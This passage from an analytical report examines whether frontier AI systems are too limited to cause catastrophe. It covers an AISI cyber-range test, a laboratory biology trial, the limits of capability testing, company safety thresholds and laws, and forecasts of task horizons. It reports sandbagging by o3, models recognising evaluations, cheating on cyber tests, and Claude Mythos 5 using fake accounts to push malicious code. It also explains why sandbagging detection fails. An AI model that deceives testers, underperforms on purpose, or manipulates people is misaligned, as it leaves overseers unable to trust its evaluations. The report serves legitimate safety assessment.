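The argument that current systems are too limited to cause a catastrophe hardly applies to the gradual loss of human influence. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a sequence in which people transfer important decisions to AI systems, gradually lose their own ability to act, and then can no longer realistically take the decisions back. Delegation alone isn't a catastrophe, since people may keep the right to decide and the ability to replace the system. The systems' competence at ordinary work drives the process. Its scale depends on how many institutions delegate and whether they keep staff who could take over again, and no test of a single model can measure either. Present limitations do slow the process. For example, OpenAI's staff still intervened in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

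### Evidence from a simulated network and a real laboratory

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes the most important recent evidence on hacking. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's earlier networks contained a weak path for models to find, but the builders of Zero Energy knew of none in it.

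The models started on a computer that could reach the network but had no passwords for it. AISI told them only to gain administrative control of the research section. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that they formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier networks. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) also reports on the test.

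| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its first success was therefore not a fluke, but the model may not always succeed. A system with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in 20.

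Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems responded to alarms. A router configuration mistake let the models appear to be inside the network, so they could skip breaking into its outward-facing machines. Zorz adds that one Windows security feature was off for technical reasons and that the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.

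Switching off the safeguards is the correct way to test the inability argument, because a refusal would show only that the developer had trained the model to refuse. The router mistake is a real gap in the evidence, though a criminal could make up for the lack of one by buying a stolen password. The missing defenders matter most. *Irregular's Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by an outside evaluator, reports that on tests of individual skills, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% at evading detection, compared with 51%. So GPT-6 Astra solved a network that its predecessor couldn't, while being hardly any better at staying hidden, a skill that Zero Energy barely tested.

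Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with AISI's result, but the targets were different and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. AISI's network, Zero Energy, was also small, ran entirely on the company's own premises and had no real users or neglected old machines. Real users can fall for a fake email and old machines often have known flaws, so a typical company may be easier to break into than Zero Energy, although a well-staffed one would be harder to stay inside.

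The best evidence that current systems are too limited comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Participants attempted tasks that together modelled part of the work of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

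Those percentages correspond to four and five people. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would detect a true doubling of the completion rate only about a quarter of the time. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. After pooling the data, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. It doesn't cover trained biologists or later models.

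The two results are evidence against using weeks of autonomy as a general test of danger. GPT-6.2 Astra took over a network in less than a day, while participants in the weeks-long biology trial got little measurable benefit from the models. The results also suggest that ability differs by domain, perhaps because hacking gives much faster feedback than laboratory work. But AISI tested models working alone in late 2026, and Hong and colleagues tested people helped by models more than a year older, so part of the difference comes from the age of the models and the design of the studies. Separating these effects from differences between domains would require a new biology trial with current models.

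### Whether tests would reveal the ability

A clean test result is reassuring only to the extent that the test would have caught the ability. Suppose that before testing there is a probability p that a system has a dangerous ability, and that the tests would reveal it with probability d. If they reveal nothing, the probability that the system has it anyway is:

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

If p is 30% and tests don't find the ability, the probability falls to about 4% when the tests detect it 90% of the time, but only to about 18% when they detect it half the time. Nobody knows d for real tests, but there are three main reasons to think it may be low.

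The most ordinary reason a test understates a model's abilities is weak elicitation, meaning that testers fail to draw out what the model can do. They may use a poor scaffold, misconfigure a tool or stop the run too early. Stopping too early has become a serious problem. Working with Irregular, AISI found in 2026 that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do in cybersecurity. It later found that raising the token limits also changes how fast the best systems appear to be improving.

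A token limit that is reasonable for one generation of models can hide the abilities of the next, and Zero Energy shows how large this effect might be. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI based its February 2026 estimates of cyber ability on runs limited to 2.5 million tokens. According to Zorz, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million. A 2.5 million limit would have stopped that run about 3% of the way through, and the model would have looked unable to complete a task it completed every time. The February tests used smaller tasks, so their limit didn't necessarily cause this error.

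Testers also have limited time. Constantin reports that AISI had pre-release access to GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. That was enough to find an ability, because one success proves that it exists. If the first runs had failed, testers would have had little time to write a better scaffold and try again. For misuse, a sensible standard is to spend at least as much on elicitation as the attacker would, and at a median cost of $168, almost anyone can afford a serious effort.

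The second reason is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test and a document saying that models that did too well would not be deployed. In some runs o3 reasoned that it should get questions wrong on purpose, and did so. Because the document gave o3 the motive, the result shows that a model can sandbag but is weaker evidence of how often one would do so unprompted.

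Sandbagging is also hard to detect. In December 2025 AISI published an exercise that tested ten detection methods. One team trained some models to underperform under certain conditions, and another team, which did not know which models these were, could not reliably identify them. Further training on the test tasks did recover the hidden performance, sometimes from a single correct example, but it could also improve models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been. This ambiguity matters little for an inability argument, because the assessor needs to know what the model can do, not why it scored low. The harder problem is that the training requires a correct example, and nobody has one for a month-long takeover.

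The third is that models can recognise tests, and so could behave differently in them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, and people would do so about 92% of the time. In April 2026 AISI reported that, despite countermeasures, an OpenClaw agent in a closed test environment had worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators, and had reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

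One set of test results is already ambiguous because the models may have recognized that they were being tested. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that during an AISI evaluation in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better in similar tests, but they disagree on whether training improved the models' behavior or the models have become better at noticing evaluations. Their dispute is about how models tend to behave, but the same doubt applies to a test of what a model can do whenever the model would have a reason to fail it.

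None of this shows that a leading model has hidden a catastrophic ability from its developer. To do so, a model would have to recognise the test, have a motive to fail it and underperform convincingly, preferably without revealing the deception in its written reasoning. A model that reasons better without written text can do this more easily. For assessing misuse, weak elicitation is the more pressing concern, because criminals will work hard to draw out a model's full abilities. Sandbagging matters most for assessing loss of control, because the model being tested is the possible adversary.

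Tests can also overstate what a model can do. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that finds the answer file without breaking into the target looks better at hacking than it is. Overstating ability is the safer error, because it makes it harder to argue that a model is too limited to cause a catastrophe. However, a model that gets around the rules of a test has shown a worrying ability of a different kind.

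### What remains when a model passes the tests

The third premise, that the system lacks the ability, is easiest to support when the system clearly fails tests, but assessors increasingly see systems pass them. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in Irregular's tests of network attack and software exploitation, so the results set no upper limit on its skill at either. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) observes that Anthropic kept its risk rating for research and development at "low" with less conviction than before, because its best task-based tests had stopped distinguishing between models.

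A model that passes a test for a dangerous ability may still lack that ability, since the test may be much easier than the real task, so the assessor needs other evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence, because it had too few respondents, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the risk, well before it automated the work completely.

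METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, because its own evaluations since the model's release had indicated that the model couldn't automate research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had. Without that later evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. Evidence gathered after release is a reasonable basis for judging a model that has been in use for months, but it can't support the decision to release one. A lack of reported catastrophes is also weak evidence about rare events and about anything a company might keep to itself.

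### What deployment adds

Even a perfect test measures a model with particular tools, a particular budget and particular partners, all of which can improve after release without any change to the model. Zorz notes that better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person steering the agent could each have improved the Zero Energy results, and that AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. That omission matters for misuse because criminals will rarely leave an agent to work alone if a hint would get it past an obstacle.

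A scaffold can supply a specific ability that a model lacks. A model that forgets its plan after several hours can keep a file of notes, as the research agent at Salesforce did for ten days. A model that makes careless mistakes can have a second copy check its work. A team of agents can combine partial successes. For example, one agent can find a password and pass it to another that has found where to use it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did something like this.

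Working in teams doesn't give agents every ability they lack. Copies of one model tend to share its blind spots, so a thousand agents may fail at the same step. The coding teams in SWE-Team-Bench often approved one another's faulty work. Teams help most where a program can check the result and discard the failures, so the fourth premise is weakest for hacking and somewhat stronger for a plan that depends on winning a government's trust.

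People can also train a released model further if they have its weights. Some developers try to prevent a model from helping with weapons by removing the relevant material from its training data. In October 2026 AISI tested this approach on open models of proteins and found it effective and selective, but not necessarily durable under further training. A model that is incapable when released can therefore become capable later if someone trains it on the missing data. AISI has also tested whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. To the extent that they can, restricting access to the original tools gives less protection.

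A developer who discovers a new danger in a closed model can add safeguards or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall an open model once it is released. In 2026 AISI estimated that two leading open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the shorter lag also held for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, an open model of similar ability would appear between about March and June 2027. AISI warns that the estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps by closed ones. If they do, people will be able to use similarly capable models with the safeguards off, as in the test.

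### Why METR's agreement has a short life

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on its models up to July. It rated the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings "low", up from "very low" in the previous report, as ai.rud.is points out. Anthropic bases this rating partly on the models' limits, saying they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It acknowledges that its assessment of the models could be wrong in four ways: their covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes, capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow, the models might recognize tests more often than it thinks, and misalignment that appears only in certain contexts might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The doubts about capabilities and test recognition bear directly on the second and third premises.

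In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mostly because of the models' limited capabilities and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

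Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. A critical verdict published under these terms is probably sincere, but reviewers who only briefly read a company's own report can't find much that the company missed.

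In Clymer and colleagues' terms, METR accepted the inability argument and found the control and trustworthiness arguments too weak to replace it. The judgement that risk is low therefore depends on the model's limited capabilities, which Anthropic is working to increase. If the next model is much more capable, the risk goes up even if the model is equally well aligned and monitored, and the developer can't keep relying on inability as its models improve. A conclusion based on strong safeguards would also need reassessing, because a more capable model might defeat them, but the developer could strengthen the safeguards as it improved the model.

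How long current systems remain too limited to cause a catastrophe depends on how far they fall short and how fast they improve. Suppose that a catastrophe requires a task horizon four times as long as the best system has, so that two doublings would close the gap. In November 2025 AISI estimated that horizons for cyber tasks were doubling every eight months, which would close the gap in 16 months. Help Net Security reports that by February 2026 AISI had lowered its estimate of the doubling time for the 80% horizon to 4.7 months. At that rate the gap would close in a little over nine months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded even the faster trend. An assessor who used the November estimate to schedule the next review would have scheduled it about seven months too late.

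On a single task, performance can change more abruptly than a steady doubling suggests. GPT-5.6 Sol failed at Zero Energy in every attempt, and its successor succeeded in every completed run. According to Constantin, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute, which had built the network, had expected it to hold for much longer. Testers can't tell from a record of complete failure whether a system is one step from success or a hundred, so they need to record how far each attempt gets as well as whether it succeeds.

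In its other review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), describes the science of loss-of-control risk as nascent and argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on that risk even for a period of months.

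Reviews also take months. METR published its conclusions on misalignment on 20 October, about three months after the period they covered. In November Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5.2, so the claim that its models were too limited to be dangerous needed to be tested again.

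## Thresholds in company policies and law

When models improve this quickly, a developer has to decide in advance what evidence would make it stop relying on a model's inability to cause a catastrophe, and what it would do next. A capability threshold formalizes that decision by specifying the level of ability at which a policy or law requires stronger safeguards. Most of the thresholds come from safety frameworks that twelve AI companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for later laws in California, New York and the European Union.

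### From autonomy to automated research

The first company policies treated autonomy as dangerous in itself. Anthropic's 2023 policy set a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, and OpenAI tracked a category called "Model Autonomy". Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, had a level for models that could rent computers and keep copies of themselves running.

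All three companies later stopped using autonomy alone as a trigger. In October 2024, Anthropic reduced its threshold to a "checkpoint" for further testing, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It had concluded that replication at the levels it first considered did not call for its next set of safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI divided Model Autonomy into three parts and set High and Critical levels for AI self-improvement. The other two, Long-range Autonomy and Autonomous Replication and Adaptation, became "research categories", which the company studies without setting levels.

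OpenAI defines Long-range Autonomy as the ability to "execute a long-horizon sequence of actions" that carries out a serious threat, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. This is the company threshold closest to the working definition of a long-horizon autonomous system, but it includes no task length, success rate or oversight interval. It also triggers very little, because OpenAI has to report on its safeguards against misalignment only if the model also reaches High or Critical in a category that has levels. OpenAI's reason in 2025 was that the threat model wasn't mature enough. That reason became weaker in July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face.

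The companies now attach their strictest conditions in this area to AI research, because a system that speeds up AI development could make every other danger arrive sooner. The table gives OpenAI's levels from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Anthropic's from version 3.4 of its policy (July 2026) and Google DeepMind's from version 3 of its framework (September 2025). Anthropic still listed 3.4 as its newest version on 2 December. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework.

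| Threshold | Ability named | Measure and level | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: AI self-improvement, High | Speeding up the company's researchers | Like giving each one a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI: AI self-improvement, Critical | Fully automated AI research | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | A halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
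| Anthropic: automated R&D | Replacing all its research scientists and engineers, or dramatically speeding up AI progress | At most five times the human cost, or double the rate of progress | Security research, logging of AI development, alignment assessments, external review |
| Anthropic: misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge | No number: sabotage has to be plausible | An account of the risk in regular reports |
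| Google DeepMind: machine-learning R&D | Automating any Google team that improves AI, or speeding up AI progress | Comparable cost, or progress substantially above historical rates | Stronger security and a safety case |
| Google DeepMind: instrumental reasoning | Enough awareness of its situation, and enough stealth, to undermine human control | No number: the company can't rule it out | Monitoring of written reasoning, then methods still under research |

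Anthropic and OpenAI both set thresholds for the acceleration of AI progress, but OpenAI's is much higher. Anthropic's threshold is double the baseline rate, or two years' worth of progress in one year. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective computing power grows 9 times. At double the rate, it grows 9², or 81 times. OpenAI's Critical threshold is a fivefold speed-up, so an advance like the one from its o1 model to o3 would take four weeks instead of about 20. In Anthropic's example, a fivefold rate would mean growth of 9⁵, or about 59,000 times, in a year. The companies use different baselines, so the comparison is rough, but a developer could pass Anthropic's threshold long before it reached OpenAI's.

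Even Anthropic's threshold is hard to reach, because progress depends on computing power as well as people. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that researchers' labour would have to become roughly four to nine times as productive to double the overall rate of progress.

### What the laws set down

The laws define the harm and leave companies to decide which abilities could cause it.

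| Law | Conduct or risk named | Level | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Expert-level help with weapons; a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; evasion of control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Large developers publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents |
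| EU Code of Practice | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Tiers that each developer sets | Developers apply the safeguards planned for each tier |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it | Help with weapons; a crime that a model commits without meaningful human intervention | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | Large developers publish a safety plan and report incidents |

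SB 53 applies the phrase "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to a model's conduct in an incident, and doesn't require the model to have any particular level of autonomy. If a user approved 200 requests without reading them while an agent emptied other people's bank accounts, a court would have to decide whether those approvals were meaningful oversight, a term the law doesn't define. This part of the definition also seems to exclude attacks that people closely direct, such as a gang steering its agents through an attack on a power grid, even though such an attack could kill hundreds of people.

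SB 53 sets no minimum duration for evasion of control. An agent that escapes for ten minutes and does a billion dollars of damage would qualify, even though it has shown no ability to sustain itself. This makes sense for a law about harm, but it means SB 53 doesn't mark the point at which systems become long-horizon.

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code comes closest to requiring thresholds that an assessor could use. A developer's tiers must be measurable and refer to capabilities, and at least one must describe capabilities that its model doesn't yet have. The developer also estimates when it will reach the next tier. But each company chooses its own tiers, so two signatories could classify the same model differently.

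New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that bring it close to California's SB 53. It is due to take effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

### Can anyone measure them?

Few of these thresholds are specific enough for a test to show whether they have been crossed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition, and no company published probabilities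 for the risks it had identified.

The benchmark sets deliberately high standards and the field is young, so low scores were to be expected. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests that more precise commitments are feasible. The scores measure whether a commitment exists, so a company can score well even if its threshold is much too high. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, helped G42 write the framework that came third. The score for Anthropic covers version 2.2 of its policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026.

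OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes a precise number, "a fifth of the time", but still can't be measured. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post criticising the threshold, points out that OpenAI defines neither a generational improvement nor "several months", both terms in the threshold. The post proposes that OpenAI halt development when METR's 50% horizon reaches two months, with an independent body judging whether it has.

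Outsiders could follow a published horizon as it approached such a threshold, which they can't do with a "superhuman research-scientist agent". But the horizon would be very hard to measure. At 167 working hours a month, timing two people on each of 50 two-month tasks would take 33,400 hours, or nearly 17 years of full-time work for one person. The result would also be as sensitive to the choice of tasks as METR's current horizons are.

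A company that wanted to avoid a halt could also get around a fixed numerical threshold by leaving certain kinds of task out of a model's training, or by testing the model with a poor scaffold. Either would shorten its measured horizon without making it safer. Fixed numbers go out of date as well. In 2024 Anthropic dropped its prespecified tests and a fixed sixfold safety margin, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance.

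Companies can also change thresholds that are stated in words, and those changes are harder to notice. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. Outsiders could discover this only because the draft gave figures.

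In July 2026, Anthropic also revised its definition of accelerated progress, specifying that constant or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI. The company argues that such a trend might just continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-reinforcing improvement. This reasoning is coherent, and Anthropic published the change, but the revision makes the threshold harder to reach. It came only four months before the company announced that the threshold had been met.

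The objections to fixed numerical thresholds are strongest when crossing one is enough to require a company to stop. They are much weaker if crossing it triggers an outside review, because a false alarm then takes up some of the reviewers' time, and the reviewers can check whether the company has trained or tested its system in ways that distort the measurement.

### Do they give warning?

OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement would probably come too late. A model reaches it only once it does research better than the best people, or once progress has been five times faster for months. By then the model could have contributed to its successors' training and to the evidence about their safety. The High level comes earlier, but it requires only stronger security as a safeguard. Anthropic acknowledges a similar gap in its own policy, writing that earlier or more easily measured thresholds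 might be sensible.

OpenAI's experience with hacking shows that it can be unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. In July 2026 its newest model, GPT-5.6, had a High rating for cybersecurity. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) quotes a critic who argued that, if the agents' behaviour that month didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

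In early August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in its next model, Astra. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was pausing work and slowing the model down. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first.

OpenAI gained more than three weeks by acting on "cannot rule out" instead of waiting for confirmation. It would have gained no time if it had started testing only after the model was in wide use. The framework requires a halt at the Critical level only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that it judges adequate. The threshold therefore led to a pause for preparation, after which OpenAI planned a release with stronger safeguards.

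The harm figures in the law can't provide this kind of warning, since nobody can count casualties in advance. In California, early warning depends on the thresholds in each developer's framework, and incident reports come after something has gone wrong.

### Who decides, and about which models?

Company executives make the decision under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors' models already pose.

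Outside reviewers have a limited role. Anthropic must obtain an external review when a risk report covers a model past the automated R&D threshold and the public version omits important evidence. According to the critical post on OpenAI's red line, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluators in the published safety assessment of GPT-5.5. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the 12 companies did not mention internal audit, and that most used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development.

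California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. The fines give companies a reason to keep their promises but also to make them vague. Unlike a promise to pause at a stated test score, a promise to "consider" pausing is almost impossible to break in a way a court could recognise.

Models used only inside a company matter most for automated research, because a model can speed up the development of its successor without ever being released. The texts treat such models differently:

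- SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.
- OpenAI requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level. At the High level for hacking, it also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use.
- Anthropic's risk reports cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, and always cover those doing large-scale, fully autonomous research. If such a model appears between reports, the company has 30 days to publish an analysis, counted from its own finding that the risk is greater.
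- Google DeepMind's 2025 framework extends its safety reviews to large-scale internal use for advanced machine-learning research.
- The RAISE Act, as first passed, counted harm from a developer's own use of a model.
- The EU's AI Act applies mainly to models on the European market. Signatories of the Code assess risks before release as well, but a model that a company never releases may fall outside the Act altogether.

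### Anthropic's announcement of 10 November 2026

In late 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the passage on AI-accelerated research in the risk disclosures of its prospectus. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its policy. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...", not on what it had observed from current models.

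The day before, Anthropic had published its safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded, with some uncertainty, that it did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the assessment concerned one model and the prospectus concerned the direction of the company's research. Mythos 5.2 was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, so the company must have relied on the other way to meet the threshold, which is doubling the rate of progress. The policy allows this if Anthropic will "observe or expect" the doubling, if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it, and if the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

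The case for counting expectations is that measurements of progress arrive late. A benchmark score reflects research that finished months earlier, and it takes several scores to identify a trend. If the pace of progress doubles in January and a company needs a year of results to confirm it, the company will have made two years' worth of progress at the old pace before it acts. The safeguards Anthropic plans for this threshold, such as logging all critical AI development and searching the logs for misconduct by people or AI systems, also take time to build. If the criterion required proof, that work would start after the safeguards were needed.

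The main loss is that outsiders can't check the judgement. They can, at least in principle, compare a measured rate with the data, but an expectation depends on forecasts. Anthropic hasn't named the future models it has in mind, or stated how much acceleration it expects or when. METR had access to internal data and estimated in November that the company's progress had roughly doubled, but Anthropic's redactions prevented it from discussing forecasts for future models. Anthropic explained that the removed information could speed up other developers. That may well be true, but the public can see very little of the reasoning behind the company's conclusion.

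The word "expect" also has no time limit. A company that thinks AI will double its rate of progress some day could declare the threshold met now, while one that wants to avoid the consequences could call every forecast too uncertain. Companies also have a reason to warn early in a prospectus, because omitting a known risk can lead to lawsuits, while an early warning does them little harm and may even impress investors who want rapid progress. The announcement alone is therefore weak evidence of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating.

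It may also have come late for a forward-looking criterion. In August Anthropic said publicly that leading indicators showed a less than twofold acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking that the mid-July models had not crossed the threshold. On 6 November Cotra concluded from METR's findings that the threshold had already been crossed.

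If Anthropic measured 1.97 in the summer and expected the trend to continue, it is hard to see why it did not already expect to reach 2. Its best answer is that the doubling must also come substantially from AI. In August it was fairly confident that other factors had caused the 2025 speed-up, though it thought AI was a key reason the faster trend was lasting. That doubt about AI's role allowed Anthropic to wait under its own wording, but would have counted in favour of declaring the threshold met under OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard.

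A company's expectation would be much easier to check if it had to include a date, a probability and a measure, for example a 70% chance that a named index will rise at twice its old rate by next June. Outsiders could then score the forecast even if the evidence behind it stayed secret. The EU Code's requirement to estimate when a model will reach the next tier is a step in this direction.

It is also unclear how much the announcement obliges Anthropic to do. GovAI explains that the company promised in its first policy to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace.

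Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, including when it has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The policy calls a model highly capable if it crosses the automated R&D threshold itself. If Anthropic meets the threshold through expectations about its overall progress, it may not have a highly capable model, and the promise would then depend on whether one is imminent. The mandatory external review depends on the same definition. In the prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

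## Forecasting when the criteria will be met

Anthropic's announcement relied on a forecast, but the company did not publish dates or probabilities. Anyone preparing for long-horizon autonomous systems needs both. A forecaster can turn a criterion into a date by choosing a level that counts as meeting it, extrapolating a measured trend to that level, and adjusting for differences between the measurement and real conditions.

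### From a level to a date

If a horizon of H hours doubles every D months, it reaches a level of L hours after t months, where:

t = D × log₂(L/H)

The best public models had a 50% horizon of 27 hours in November 2026, and Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months. Reaching a work-month of 167 hours would take 2.6 more doublings, and reaching a work-year of 2,000 hours would take 6.2. The table also gives the dates for the seven-month doubling time that METR first reported.

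| Level, at 50% success | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Work-month | 9 months (September 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
| Work-year | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |

An error in the starting horizon affects the dates much less than an error in the doubling time. If the true horizon in November was half or twice the measured one, every date in the first column moves by 3.6 months. Using a doubling time of seven months instead of 3.6 nearly doubles the wait until each date. Past data don't show which doubling time to use, because the result has varied with the period measured. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. An estimate from a short recent period reflects a change of pace sooner, but it is based on fewer models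 and is noisier.

The forecaster also has to choose a success rate. A system that fails half the time doesn't meet the working definition of a long-horizon autonomous system, because someone would have to check its work. If the best models have the same ratio between their 80% and 50% horizons as GPT-5 did, their 80% horizon is about five hours, and it reaches a work-month after 18 months, compared with nine for the 50% horizon.

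For some criteria, nobody knows which horizon to choose. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, used METR's horizons to predict when a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that it's unclear what horizon this corresponds to, or whether any finite one would do. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they estimate how quickly uplift − 1 doubles. This avoids having to choose a horizon, but it requires measuring uplift well, and estimates of uplift often come from engineers' own impressions.

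### Adjusting for real work

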